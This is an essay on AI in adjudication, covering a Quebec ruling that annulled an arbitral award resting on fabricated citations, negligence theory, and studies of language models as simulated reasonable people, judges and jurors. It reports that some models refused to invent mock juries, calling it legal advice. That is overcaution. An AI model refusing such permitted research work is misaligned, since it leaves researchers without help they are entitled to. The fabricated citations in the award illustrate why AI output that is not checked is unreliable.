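The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned an arbitrator who apparently relied on AI without the parties' agreement. Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, claimed an estimated $1,225,000 for 23 months in which it had beds available but no residents. The public health body replied that Osman had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The arbitrator agreed and dismissed the claim in August 2025.

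The award cited an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The case numbers led to unrelated decisions. Judge Martin Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check the result. In April 2026 he set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

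The arbitrator's conclusion may nevertheless have been right. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the deadline was unlawful, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a comparable notice requirement in another contract. A dataset that recorded only outcomes would label the case "claim dismissed", which might be correct, but including the reasons would also train a model on citations to five sources that do not exist.

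Sheehan objected to how the arbitrator had reached the decision, because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide and were entitled to that person's judgment. He also quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who receives a finished draft can decide without testing a first impression in this way.

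The ruling doesn't forbid AI in arbitration. Sheehan accepted that a case might end differently if an arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor point. The American Arbitration Association is also in a stronger position than the Quebec arbitrator, because its users agree in advance to let a machine write the draft. Their consent addresses much of the complaint about delegation, but it doesn't make the human review more careful.

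Quebec's courts have set a stricter limit for their own judges. In September 2026 they jointly issued guidelines that treat judging as a human responsibility (The Canadian Press, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). The lawyer Kyla Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) explains that judges may use generative AI to revise or translate text they have written themselves, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. A Quebec judge could not follow the association's procedure under these rules, even with a careful final review.

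### Written reasons and a human signature

The association's best defence is that its tool learns from arbitrators' reasoning and not just from who won. If an arbitrator explains that a claim failed because the contractor gave notice 40 days late, a model can learn that the deadline mattered and that the contractor's poor workmanship did not. A developer can also find an award that relies on a repealed statute, which the label "claim dismissed" would not show.

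Reasons are still selective, because an arbitrator writes them to justify a result and may leave out evidence that pointed the other way. They also can't show what another competent arbitrator would have decided. In the Quebec case, one party pointed to another arbitration in which the arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. Twenty annotators labelling one photograph can reveal a split of eleven to nine, but a dispute normally produces only one award. Where a contract requires "reasonable" notice or "satisfactory" work, 1,500 awards with one decision each may provide little evidence of how much arbitrators disagree.

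The other safeguard is that the association makes the human who signs responsible for finding and correcting every mistake in the draft. Gorer warns that arbitrators may become reviewers of a machine's work and accept its conclusions too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

An experiment in medicine supports the concern. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists classified only about 46% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. The drop was larger for the least experienced, from about 80% to about 20%.

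Judges don't always follow a machine, however. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. Arbitrators may behave like those judges or like the radiologists. A judge given a risk score still has to make and explain the decision, whereas an arbitrator given a complete draft award will find it easiest to agree. But an arbitrator has more time than a radiologist reading a single image, and must sign a binding decision.

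Familiarity with AI is not a reliable safeguard either. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). Some may have found their tools accurate, but others may have stopped checking.

The Quebec arbitrator's mistakes were discovered because anybody could look up the citations. A draft that cites real cases but leaves out an email in the evidence would be harder to catch. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone could recognise excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors.

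The association could start by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome of a draft, and comparing that figure with how often arbitrators disagree when they work separately on the same files. Suppose two arbitrators reach different outcomes in 20% of files. If reviewers judge independently, they should then change the outcome in at least 11% of files, even if every draft matches the majority view among arbitrators. (If each arbitrator departs from the majority with probability p, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 20% when p is about 11%.) If reviewers changed only 2% of outcomes, they would probably be deferring to the draft.

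A more direct test would use closed cases, where nobody's money is at stake. Some arbitrators would receive the tool's draft, some a draft with a planted error, such as a missed payment or the wrong contract edition, and some only the parties' submissions. The association could then count how many planted errors the arbitrators catch and see whether those without a draft reach different results.

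## Negligence: what people mean by reasonable care

Careful arbitrators can disagree about what "reasonable" notice means in a contract, and the same word is central to the law of negligence. A person who accidentally injures someone usually has to pay damages only if they failed to take reasonable care. In the United States, a jury normally decides whether their care was reasonable.

Suppose an engineer is labelling negligence cases to train a model. In one case, a customer fell at a café with steep steps and no handrail. The engineer has to label it "negligent" or "not negligent", but it isn't obvious what would make either label correct.

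### What people do and what they ought to do

*How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) sorts legal theories into three groups. On a descriptive account, reasonable care is the care people ordinarily take, so the engineer could count how many cafés with similar steps have a handrail. On a prescriptive account, it is the care people ought to take, whatever they do. A hybrid account uses both kinds of information.

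Common practice is the easiest standard of care to measure, and courts accept it as evidence of what is reasonable, but someone who follows it can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal case, a tug without a reliable radio lost the barges it was towing in a storm. A radio could have brought a warning, but the owner argued that tugs did not usually carry one. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common care, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. The court held the owner liable.

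An engineer who labelled tugs by common practice at the time would have marked every tug without a radio as reasonable, and a model trained on those labels would have repeated the industry's mistake. Other owners' practice is still informative, because if nearly every tug had carried a radio, an owner without one would have needed a good excuse.

### The Hand formula

Hand later proposed a way to work out what people ought to do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbour with nobody aboard, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula’s Unequal Inputs*, describes the test that Hand set out. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the added probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

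B < P × L

The harbour was crowded and boats were constantly moving barges, so Hand thought it fair to require somebody aboard during daylight working hours.

Suppose the café owner could buy a $50 mat that would remove a 1% chance of a customer slipping and suffering a $10,000 injury. PL is 0.01 × $10,000, or $100. The mat costs less than that, so not buying it is negligent. A handrail costs $500 and would remove a 4% chance of an equally costly fall on the steps. PL is $400, which is less than the cost of the handrail, so not buying it isn't negligent, even though the steps are four times as dangerous as the floor.

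The label for the handrail changes if the true chance of a fall is above 5% ($500 / $10,000). It also changes if 4% is the yearly risk and the rail would last ten years, because the $500 would then prevent about $4,000 of expected harm.

Courts rarely have such figures. Jaeger describes one exception, in which a company complained that its bank had missed forged cheques because the bank examined only a small random share of signatures. Examining every cheque would have cost about $125,000 more a year and prevented few further losses, if any, and the appeal court sided with the bank. Judges rarely, if ever, give juries the formula, according to *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025). The formula's supporters reply that jurors do a rough version of the calculation without instructions.

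### Equal freedom and the jury

Legal theorists who follow Immanuel Kant object to adding up costs and benefits across people. They hold that nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent, because that uses them as a means to somebody else's ends. On the strictest version of this view, the cost of avoiding a significant risk is irrelevant.

*Bolton v. Stone* (1951) comes close to this position. A ball flew out of an English cricket club's ground and injured a woman on the road outside. Britain's highest court ruled for the club because such an accident was very unlikely. Lord Reid thought judges should consider how likely and how serious an injury was, but not how hard it would have been to prevent. In his view, a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. In a later case he gave the difficulty of prevention a small role,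 suggesting that people should remove even a minor risk if they can do so easily. Jaeger notes that no scholar of this school has put a number on "significant", so an engineer could not calculate the labels.

The engineer could instead avoid the theories and use the verdict of a properly instructed jury. A verdict is a fact someone can look up, but it exists only for cases that juries decided, and another jury might have disagreed. The table applies each candidate to the handrail.

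| Source of the label | Label for the missing handrail |
|---|---|
| What most people do | "Not negligent" if most similar cafés have no handrail |
| What people ought to do, all reasons considered | "Negligent" if the reasons for a handrail outweigh those against it, money being only one of them |
| The Hand formula | "Not negligent", because $500 is more than $400 |
| Respect for others' equal freedom | "Negligent" if a 4% chance of a $10,000 injury is significant |
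| A jury's verdict | Unknown until a jury decides |

Hiring legal experts as annotators would not remove the choice. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey of over 600 American law professors, in which 84% thought that custom should inform judgments of what is reasonable, 70% chose what is good or fair, and 40% chose efficiency, so many must have chosen more than one. By contrast, when Jaeger tried some negligence cases on a small class of law and economics students at Vanderbilt University, they almost unanimously applied a purely economic test.

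### How lay people weigh cost and risk

Jaeger's 2025 article reports five experiments with 1,046 Americans recruited online. Each person read one short case that stated B, P and L in plain language, then rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant had been negligent. In the first experiment, a farmer chose the cheaper of two farming methods, and a landslide destroyed a neighbour's barn. Depending on the version, the safer method would have cost $6 or $100,000 more, the risk of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000.

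Jaeger chose the numbers so that the cheap precaution always cost less than PL and the expensive one always cost more, so only the change in cost could alter the verdict under the formula. If ratings also rose with the probability or size of the harm, people were giving risk more weight than the formula does.

The second and third experiments concerned a cricket ball that flew into a park and injured someone. An individual owned the cricket ground in one and a company ran it in the other. The fourth and fifth used the farmers scenario again with new numbers, and the text of the fifth also included the calculation and which method a cost-benefit analysis favoured.

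| Experiment | Average rating, cheap / expensive precaution | Average rating, high / low probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer | 5.9 / 4.3 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
| 2. Cricket, individual | 7.0 / 6.2 | 6.8 / 6.3 |
| 3. Cricket, company | No significant difference | 7.2 / 6.5 |
| 4. Farmer, new numbers | 5.5 / 4.7 | 5.8 / 4.4 |
| 5. Farmer, with the sum done | 6.3 / 5.0 | 6.1 / 5.1 |

A higher probability raised the ratings in all five experiments. The size of the harm had a clear separate effect only in the second. Probability still mattered when participants were given the results of the arithmetic, so poor arithmetic can't explain its effect. Cost also affected the ratings in four of the five experiments. In the last two experiments, Jaeger changed cost and probability by the same factor, and their effects did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that people care more about probability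 than about cost.

Some verdicts contradicted the formula by a wide margin. Among participants who read one version, 44% found Dylan negligent for not spending $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, although PL was only $800. In the second experiment, 69% found negligence even when a $14,400 net would have removed only a 1% chance of a $600 injury.

The café's handrail is a much closer case, because it costs only a quarter more than the harm it would prevent. Jaeger tested close cases too. In one version of the fifth experiment, the safer method cost $9,000 more and would have removed a 60% chance of losing a $10,000 barn, so PL was $6,000. Participants read that a cost-benefit analysis favoured the riskier method, yet the average rating was still at least 5.8 out of 8. The handrail's 4% risk is far lower than 60%, but most people found negligence over the cricket net at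 1%. Many lay judges would therefore probably call the missing handrail negligent. An engineer who calculated the label from the formula would enter "not negligent", but a majority vote might well produce "negligent".

### What else affects the verdict

B, P and L together explained at most 21% of the variation in ratings. Knowing that every case ended in an accident probably influenced them too. Tobia and colleagues describe a study in which mock jurors judged how a therapist had handled a possibly dangerous patient. Of those told that the patient had become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those told that there had been no violence and 9% of those told nothing about the outcome. Legally, negligence depends on whether the therapist acted reasonably beforehand, so anyone collecting negligence labels has to decide whether to tell annotators the outcome.

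Annotators' verdicts can also depend on what they learn about other people's behaviour. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) reported four earlier experiments in which verdicts depended on what others did and never on whether the precaution was worth its cost. In one, participants learned that either 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution. The 2025 experiments left out such information, and cost then affected verdicts. Jaeger suspects that common practice had outweighed cost in the earlier experiments. Their instructions also spoke of "ordinary care", which may have led participants to think about custom.

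Annotators' explanations may not show which facts influenced them. In the cricket case against the company, participants said cost, probability and the size of the harm mattered about equally, but only probability had a significant effect on their ratings. A project that asks annotators for reasons should therefore also vary the facts and see which changes alter the labels.

### Between the average and the ideal

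In the 2018 experiments, Tobia asked people for amounts instead of verdicts. In the first, 48 people gave a reasonable figure for each of twenty quantities, such as the number of books a person reads in a year. Tobia compared their answers with the average and ideal figures that participants in an earlier study had given. The reasonable figure fell between the two for 17 of the 20 quantities, compared with about seven expected by chance. When Tobia asked another 59 people to answer as if they were on a jury, the reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 18.

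A third experiment used quantities that come up in law. For example, people put the average time for returning a product at four weeks, the ideal at six and the legally reasonable time at five. Tobia concludes that people judge reasonableness by a mixture of what is common and what is good.

The figures support that conclusion more strongly for groups than for individuals. If half the participants had given the typical four weeks and half the ideal six, the mean would also have been five. A label of "five weeks" could therefore hide disagreement among participants, just as a majority label hides a split vote.

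Tobia and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They proposed that the many uses of "reasonable" have a common core, although many lawyers assume the word is flexible and has no shared meaning across legal systems. They asked 2,351 people in ten countries about 33 things, and each person gave either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable figure. In nine countries, the median reasonable figure lay between the other two medians, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions.

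In India, the reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal only 30% of the time, about what chance would produce. Indian participants also put the ideal share of pupils who suffer bullying above the average share, so some of them may have misunderstood the questions. Counting ties also raises the measured support for the theory. Americans gave 24 hours as the average, the ideal and the reasonable notice for a landlord's visit, which counts as support for a mixture even though all three figures were the same. Without ties, Lithuania's score drops from 100% to 48.5%.

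The other nine countries shared a pattern, but their figures often differed. Italian participants considered 20 loud events a year reasonable at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, while American participants said 10. These differences suggest that a label from one group can be wrong for another, even if both understand the word in the same way. The figures don't measure national attitudes, because the researchers recruited people in different ways. The Lithuanian participants, for example, were 20 years old on average, and the Dutch were 46.

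A negligence label also needs a cut-off, which neither study provides. If 24 hours' notice is reasonable, a landlord who gives 20 hours may or may not have acted unreasonably.

### Why standards resist labelling

Kaplow explained that part of what a legal standard requires is decided after the act. A jury that blames the café for having no handrail applies the duty of reasonable care and also helps decide what that duty requires. Training a model on thousands of such verdicts would settle those requirements in advance, as a legal rule does, but café owners could not read them and no legislature would have voted on them.

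Kaplow's analysis also suggests writing a rule when the same situation comes up often, because drafting a rule once can take less work than judging every case separately. For example, a building code could require a handrail beside any flight of more than three steps, but courts would still need the standard for everything the code left out.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules always leave something out. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature Hart called open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but its drafters may never have thought about a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought that where conduct varies too much for uniform rules, the law needs a "variable standard" such as reasonable care.

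A list of features can't fully replace the standard of reasonable care, because a new case may depend on a fact the list omits. Suppose annotators record whether there was a spill on a café floor, whether the owner knew about it, and whether it stayed there for more than ten minutes. Those features don't cover an owner who left the spill because a customer had collapsed. Adding "no emergency" to the list handles that case but not the next unexpected one. A model that learns from whole descriptions doesn't need a list, and a language model may well treat the collapse as relevant. But if the training cases include no emergencies, their labels can't show how much delay an emergency excuses.

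Standards also change over time, as the European court's view of gender recognition did. A tug without a radio was presumably acceptable before reliable sets were available, but in 1932 a court found it unacceptable. The ruling gave other owners a reason to buy radios, so it probably changed the common practice that later courts would consider.

Finally, a label can agree with the right verdict and still lack the authority to decide a case. Jaeger argues that leaving reasonable care to juries respects the community's values, and cites the legal scholar Catharine Wells, who thinks a verdict carries weight because people with different outlooks investigated the case and argued until they agreed. Twelve annotators who never met have not done that, even if they all choose the answer a jury would have. The UK Supreme Court went further in 2014, calling evidence of how ordinary people would have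 acted "beside the point" because the reasonable person is a legal standard that the court itself must apply.

### Bare verdicts and public opinion

Juries, like annotators, usually decide without giving reasons, so the lack of an explanation can't by itself disqualify a label. Juries differ from annotators mainly in their procedure. Both sides present evidence and question witnesses, the jurors deliberate, and a judge can overturn a verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

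Deliberation may change fewer minds than one would expect. Jaeger cites mock-jury research by Reid Hastie and colleagues in which only 23% of jurors who began with a definite verdict changed it, and the larger faction tended to win. A panel of annotators who had seen the same evidence might therefore predict many verdicts, but the losing side would have had no chance to answer the case against it.

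Courts also need a check on their own beliefs about ordinary people, since a judge who describes what a reasonable consumer would think may be describing what judges think. Tobia notes that some American courts require a survey or similar evidence that an advertisement misleads people. In the Netherlands, where judges consider public opinion when deciding what is reasonable, researchers have compared the "common view" in landmark judgments with what the public thinks.

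The way a panel divides could help an American judge decide whether to leave the question of care to the jury, as the judge should if reasonable people could disagree about it. A judge who applied the Hand formula to Dylan's $100,000 precaution might conclude that nobody could reasonably find negligence, but 44% of the participants found it. Jaeger argues that courts should be wary of taking such cases away from juries.

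The 44% doesn't prove that Dylan was negligent, because some participants may have been reacting to the ruined barn. A court that wanted this kind of evidence could ask for a survey that tells only half the participants about the landslide and reports the full split in each half instead of a majority label. Asking a language model the same questions is appealing partly because such surveys take time and money.

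## Language models as substitutes for the reasonable person

In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a man sued for a $23 million fighter jet that Pepsi had advertised on television in exchange for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim, holding that "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Pepsi had aimed the advertisement at teenagers, and Wood had to work out for herself how they would understand it.

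Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes that judges in this position could ask language models how ordinary people see the matter. He cites an estimate of $65,000 for a survey by the US government and industry figures of $10,000 to $60,000 for a mock trial, whereas thousands of answers from a model cost very little. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey about 25 years old.

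### Model sessions as experimental subjects

A model's answer to a question about reasonable care may just repeat something in its training data, which includes the Hand formula and many decided cases. Models also tend to give the answer a question seems to invite. If a prompt shows two versions of an accident side by side, the model may treat them differently only because they appear together.

Arbel deals with both problems by treating separate sessions with a model as the participants in a randomised experiment:

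1. He takes a case and varies one fact, such as whether 90% or 10% of people take a certain precaution.
2. He opens a new session for every answer, using a programming interface through which the model keeps no memory of earlier sessions.
3. Each session gets only one version. Where the original experiment showed different people different versions, he assigns them at random.
4. He compares the average ratings.

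effect = average rating for one version − average rating for the other

Subtracting one average from the other protects against memorised verdicts. Suppose a model has learned from so many cases about icy pavements that it adds three points to the rating of anyone who failed to spread salt. Both averages include those three points, so they cancel out. Arbel also chose experiments in which people's judgments had contradicted the textbooks, so a model that recited legal doctrine would produce the wrong pattern.

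In half of the runs, the prompt also included a persona for the model to play, such as a married 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat. These personas add variety and move the model away from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

The method can't rule out that a model has learned the results of the original experiments. All three were published in law reviews by 2021, years before developers trained these models. Arbel acknowledges that some leakage is possible. A better test would use an experiment run on people after the models' training ended.

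The experiments also cover only seven or eight models, so their thousands of sessions are not equivalent to asking thousands of people. Asking one model repeatedly just measures that model more precisely.

### Right direction, wrong size

The table compares the effects in two of the replications. The models' figures are averages for the runs with personas.

| Change in the case | Rating | People | Models |
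|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence, 21-point scale | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking | Negligence, 21-point scale | +1.11, not significant | +4.41 |
| The lie is about reward points, not the product | Importance of the lie, 1 to 7 | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie is about reward points, not the product | Buyer's consent, 1 to 7 | +1.04 | +0.35 |

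The negligence figures come from a repeat of one of Jaeger's 2021 experiments, with seven models and 99 personas. Both people and the models gave common practice more weight than cost, but the ratio was 4.5 for people and only 2.2 for the models. Without personas, the models' ratio fell to about 1.3. A lawyer who relied on the models without personas to choose a lead argument would have concluded that the two were almost equally persuasive. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave cost more weight than common practice even with personas.

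Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's study was too small to detect a real effect of cost on people. The second explanation is more plausible in light of Jaeger's later experiments, where cost did affect people's verdicts. The cases in those experiments, however, did not mention common practice.

The consent experiment repeats one by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he consented more fully when told that lie than when lied to about the product. Eight models, playing 202 personas between them, reproduced both judgments on average, and seven of the eight models showed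 each one.

The models differ from people more in the ratings themselves than in the effects. For the lie about points, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 out of 7, and the models rated it at 2.42. The middle of the scale is 4, so people leaned towards consent and the models leaned clearly against it. A court that used the models to find out whether ordinary people see consent in such a case would have got the wrong answer, even though the effect has the right sign.

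In the contract experiment, a customer discovers a $2.99 fee on every payment. The salesperson and a flyer had promised no fees, but the fine print allowed one. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had asked lay people and legal professionals how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel put the same questions to eight models, with 127 simulated respondents. All eight rated enforcement highest, consent next and fairness lowest, as lay people had.

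Legal professionals had given the same ranking, though, so the ranking can't show whose opinions the models reproduce. When Arbel measured the distance between average ratings, five models were closer to lay people and three to the professionals, a split that could easily be due to chance. Personas moved the average model's ratings about 0.3 points closer to lay people's on each question.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. That could still help a regulator choose between two wordings of a warning, but it would have helped Wood much less. She needed to know whether a reasonable person could have taken the offer seriously, which depends on how many people would, not on what would change that number. Arbel imagines a judge writing that "GPT-4 suggests 68% of teenagers" would see an offer and then discounting the finding on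 legal grounds. His own experiments give a more basic reason to discount it, because the models got percentages of this kind wrong.

### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco tested the amounts directly, using 25 quantities, 13 of them from Tobia's 2018 experiments. They recruited 500 people and asked about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one, so the comparison with the models is based on roughly 250 people. They also asked 26 models from six developers each question 20 times per model.

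They compared the two sets of answers in three ways:

- Spread: whether people's answers lie further from their own median than the models' answers do from theirs. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions.
- Overall shape: the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of people and the share of model answers below it. This was significant on 23 questions.
- Direction: how often a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. The result differed significantly from 50% on 19 questions.

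The size of the gaps is more informative than their statistical significance, because even small differences can be significant with about 500 model answers per question, and 20 answers from one model are not independent of each other. The table gives some of the largest gaps, along with a smaller one for traffic stops.

| Reasonable amount | Median, people | Median, models | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
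|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 94% |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 79% |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months | 78% |

Patel and colleagues think these answers may lean towards governments and companies. They still conclude that the models did well, and that neither the models' mean nor their median was "wildly divergent" from people's on any question.

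That is a fair description of most of the questions. None of the tests found a difference on construction delays or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them. But it is hard to accept for detention, where the median person thought up to 10 days was reasonable and the median model allowed 90, nine times as long.

The figure of 90 days probably comes from American immigration law, which generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order. The models may have repeated that period instead of estimating what people find reasonable. The training data surely contains this answer, although Patel and colleagues think it is unlikely to contain the answers to their questions. Arbel's subtraction would not have helped, because each question had only one version.

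A detainee who asks a chatbot how long the government may hold them would want to know about the 90 days. But that answer is a badly wrong estimate of public opinion, and a court that wanted to check the law against ordinary people's views would get an answer that just repeats the law.

### A small demographic lean

Patel and colleagues also compared the models with groups of people across all 25 questions at once. They put the answers on a common scale and calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers follow exactly the same pattern.

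| Group | Similarity to models | Comparison group | Similarity to models | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.706 | Aged 18–44 | 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 | 0.25 |

The effect size is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of the scores. Even at the largest effect size, 0.25, a randomly drawn score for the more educated group would be higher than one for the less educated group only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' scores did not differ. For men and women, the figure is about 53%.

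All four gaps are highly statistically significant, partly because the researchers drew thousands of simulated sets of answers from the same 250 or so people, and with enough draws almost any gap becomes significant. The human groups differed clearly on only three of the 25 questions. The lean towards older people may also depend on the subject, since most of the models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested on everyday morals were closest to people under 30.

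The models seem to match white, male, older and more educated people slightly better, but the differences between demographic groups are much smaller than the gap between the models and people in general. If the models' answers on detention were replaced with those of any of these groups, the figure would be far closer to 10 days than to 90.

### When every answer is 24 hours

The models almost always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. The median answer among the Americans whom Tobia and colleagues surveyed was also 24 hours, but their answers varied more. Comparing only the medians would miss this difference.

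The law requires reasonable notice so that a court can consider the circumstances. Two hours may be enough for a leaking pipe, and 24 hours may be too little for a week of building work. A decision-maker who always requires 24 hours is applying a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues make this point about several of their questions. But their questions didn't mention leaks or building work, so a model that gave one answer might still adjust it when given those details.

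Uniform answers are more harmful when engineers use them as labels. Suppose a landlord gave 20 hours' notice and 60 out of 100 people would call this unreasonable. A label matching that split would be 60%. A model that always requires 24 hours would output "unreasonable" every time, making the label 100%. A system trained on such labels would predict "unreasonable" with near certainty in this case, so an operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would never send it.

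Engineers can recover disagreement among annotators if they kept the individual votes, but a model that gives the same answer every time produces no disagreement to recover. Asking more models may not help, since models from six different developers all answered 24 hours.

Patel and colleagues report the typical distance from the median answer for 22 of the questions. By this measure, the models varied less than people on 13 questions, equally on four and more on five. On detention, the typical distance was 60 days for the models and eight days for people, so labels for that question would depend heavily on which model the engineers used.

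Engineers who train a system on machine-made labels should at least test it on labels made by people. If the same model labels both the training examples and the test examples, the system will score well by copying that model, including its mistakes.

### Models as judges

A uniform answer is more useful when the law settles the question. In a lecture in April 2026, Eric Posner described an experiment in which human judges and language models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

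In an earlier experiment that involved more judgment, Posner and Saran (2025, *Judge AI*) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent and not by sympathy. Law students had responded the same way as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

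Whether this is a fault depends on one's view of judging. Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal might prefer GPT-4o. In the lecture, Posner replied by asking whether anyone would want law students as judges.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing three models with lay people and legal professionals. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law, whereas people balanced the two. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. Rigidity is a more serious problem for negligence than for a technical question of jurisdiction, because judging reasonable care requires weighing considerations that no instruction has ranked.

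The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same when comparing models' sentences for two fictional crimes with those of 123 retired judges. Less variation is welcome in sentencing, where two people who did the same thing should get similar punishments, but it is a defect in a tool meant to show how far people disagree.

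Language models can be less biased than people in some ways and more biased in others. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a person's prestige, such as a respected occupation, influenced the models less than it influences people. But the models showed a stronger tendency than people to see victims as more virtuous because someone had wronged them.

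### Models as jurors

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, first asked models to invent realistic juries. Some refused on the grounds that this would be legal advice. Others produced juries that included a 102-year-old who worked as a marine biologist and DJ, and a paper company manager called Michael Scott, the main character of the television comedy *The Office*.

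For the main experiment, the researchers therefore had about 1,200 real adults read about a robbery trial in which another defendant's confession implicated the accused. Each person read one of four wordings of the confession, which either named the accused or only hinted at him, and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find him guilty. The researchers then gave three models each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked them to predict that person's rating.

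| Model | Average size of error | Average error, with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that none of the three models can stand in for jurors. They compare the models' errors with 2.03, the average distance between a person's rating and the group's average. All three models had larger errors, so a program that ignored everyone's background and always gave the group's average would have been more accurate.

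The comparison is a demanding test for GPT-4.1, however. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen people would differ by about 2.9 points (2.03 × √2). If the errors measure the distance from each matched person, GPT-4.1 was a slightly better stand-in for a juror than a random member of the public. Its average rating was also almost exactly right. Claude's was more than two points too low, so a defence lawyer who relied on it would have seriously underestimated the confession.

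Some of the models made larger errors when they imitated people with low incomes, less education or a minority background. In early trials, the researchers noticed that the models paired identities with predictable opinions. A simulated Latina nurse tended to bring up discrimination, and a white veteran to emphasise law and order. Personas can therefore make a model's answers more varied without reproducing the disagreements that real people have.

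Training an open model on the mock jurors' answers made it considerably more accurate, but this required collecting those answers first. This experiment, like those by Arbel and by Patel and colleagues, used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### The case for a reference point

Arbel compares models to a dictionary, which a judge can consult and then depart from, and does not want them to decide cases. He thinks they are most suitable where the legal question is what people actually understand, such as whether a label would mislead a reasonable consumer. A regulator could show some simulated shoppers only the words "made from natural fruit" on a juice carton, show others the full ingredient list, including artificial flavours, and compare their beliefs about the juice.

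Negligence also involves what people ought to do, so the models would supply only part of the answer in those cases. Arbel still sees a benefit, because a judge who rules against the models' estimate of public opinion would have to defend the ruling as a choice about what the law should require, rather than present it as a fact about ordinary people. Without the models, a highly educated judge often has no evidence and relies on intuition alone.

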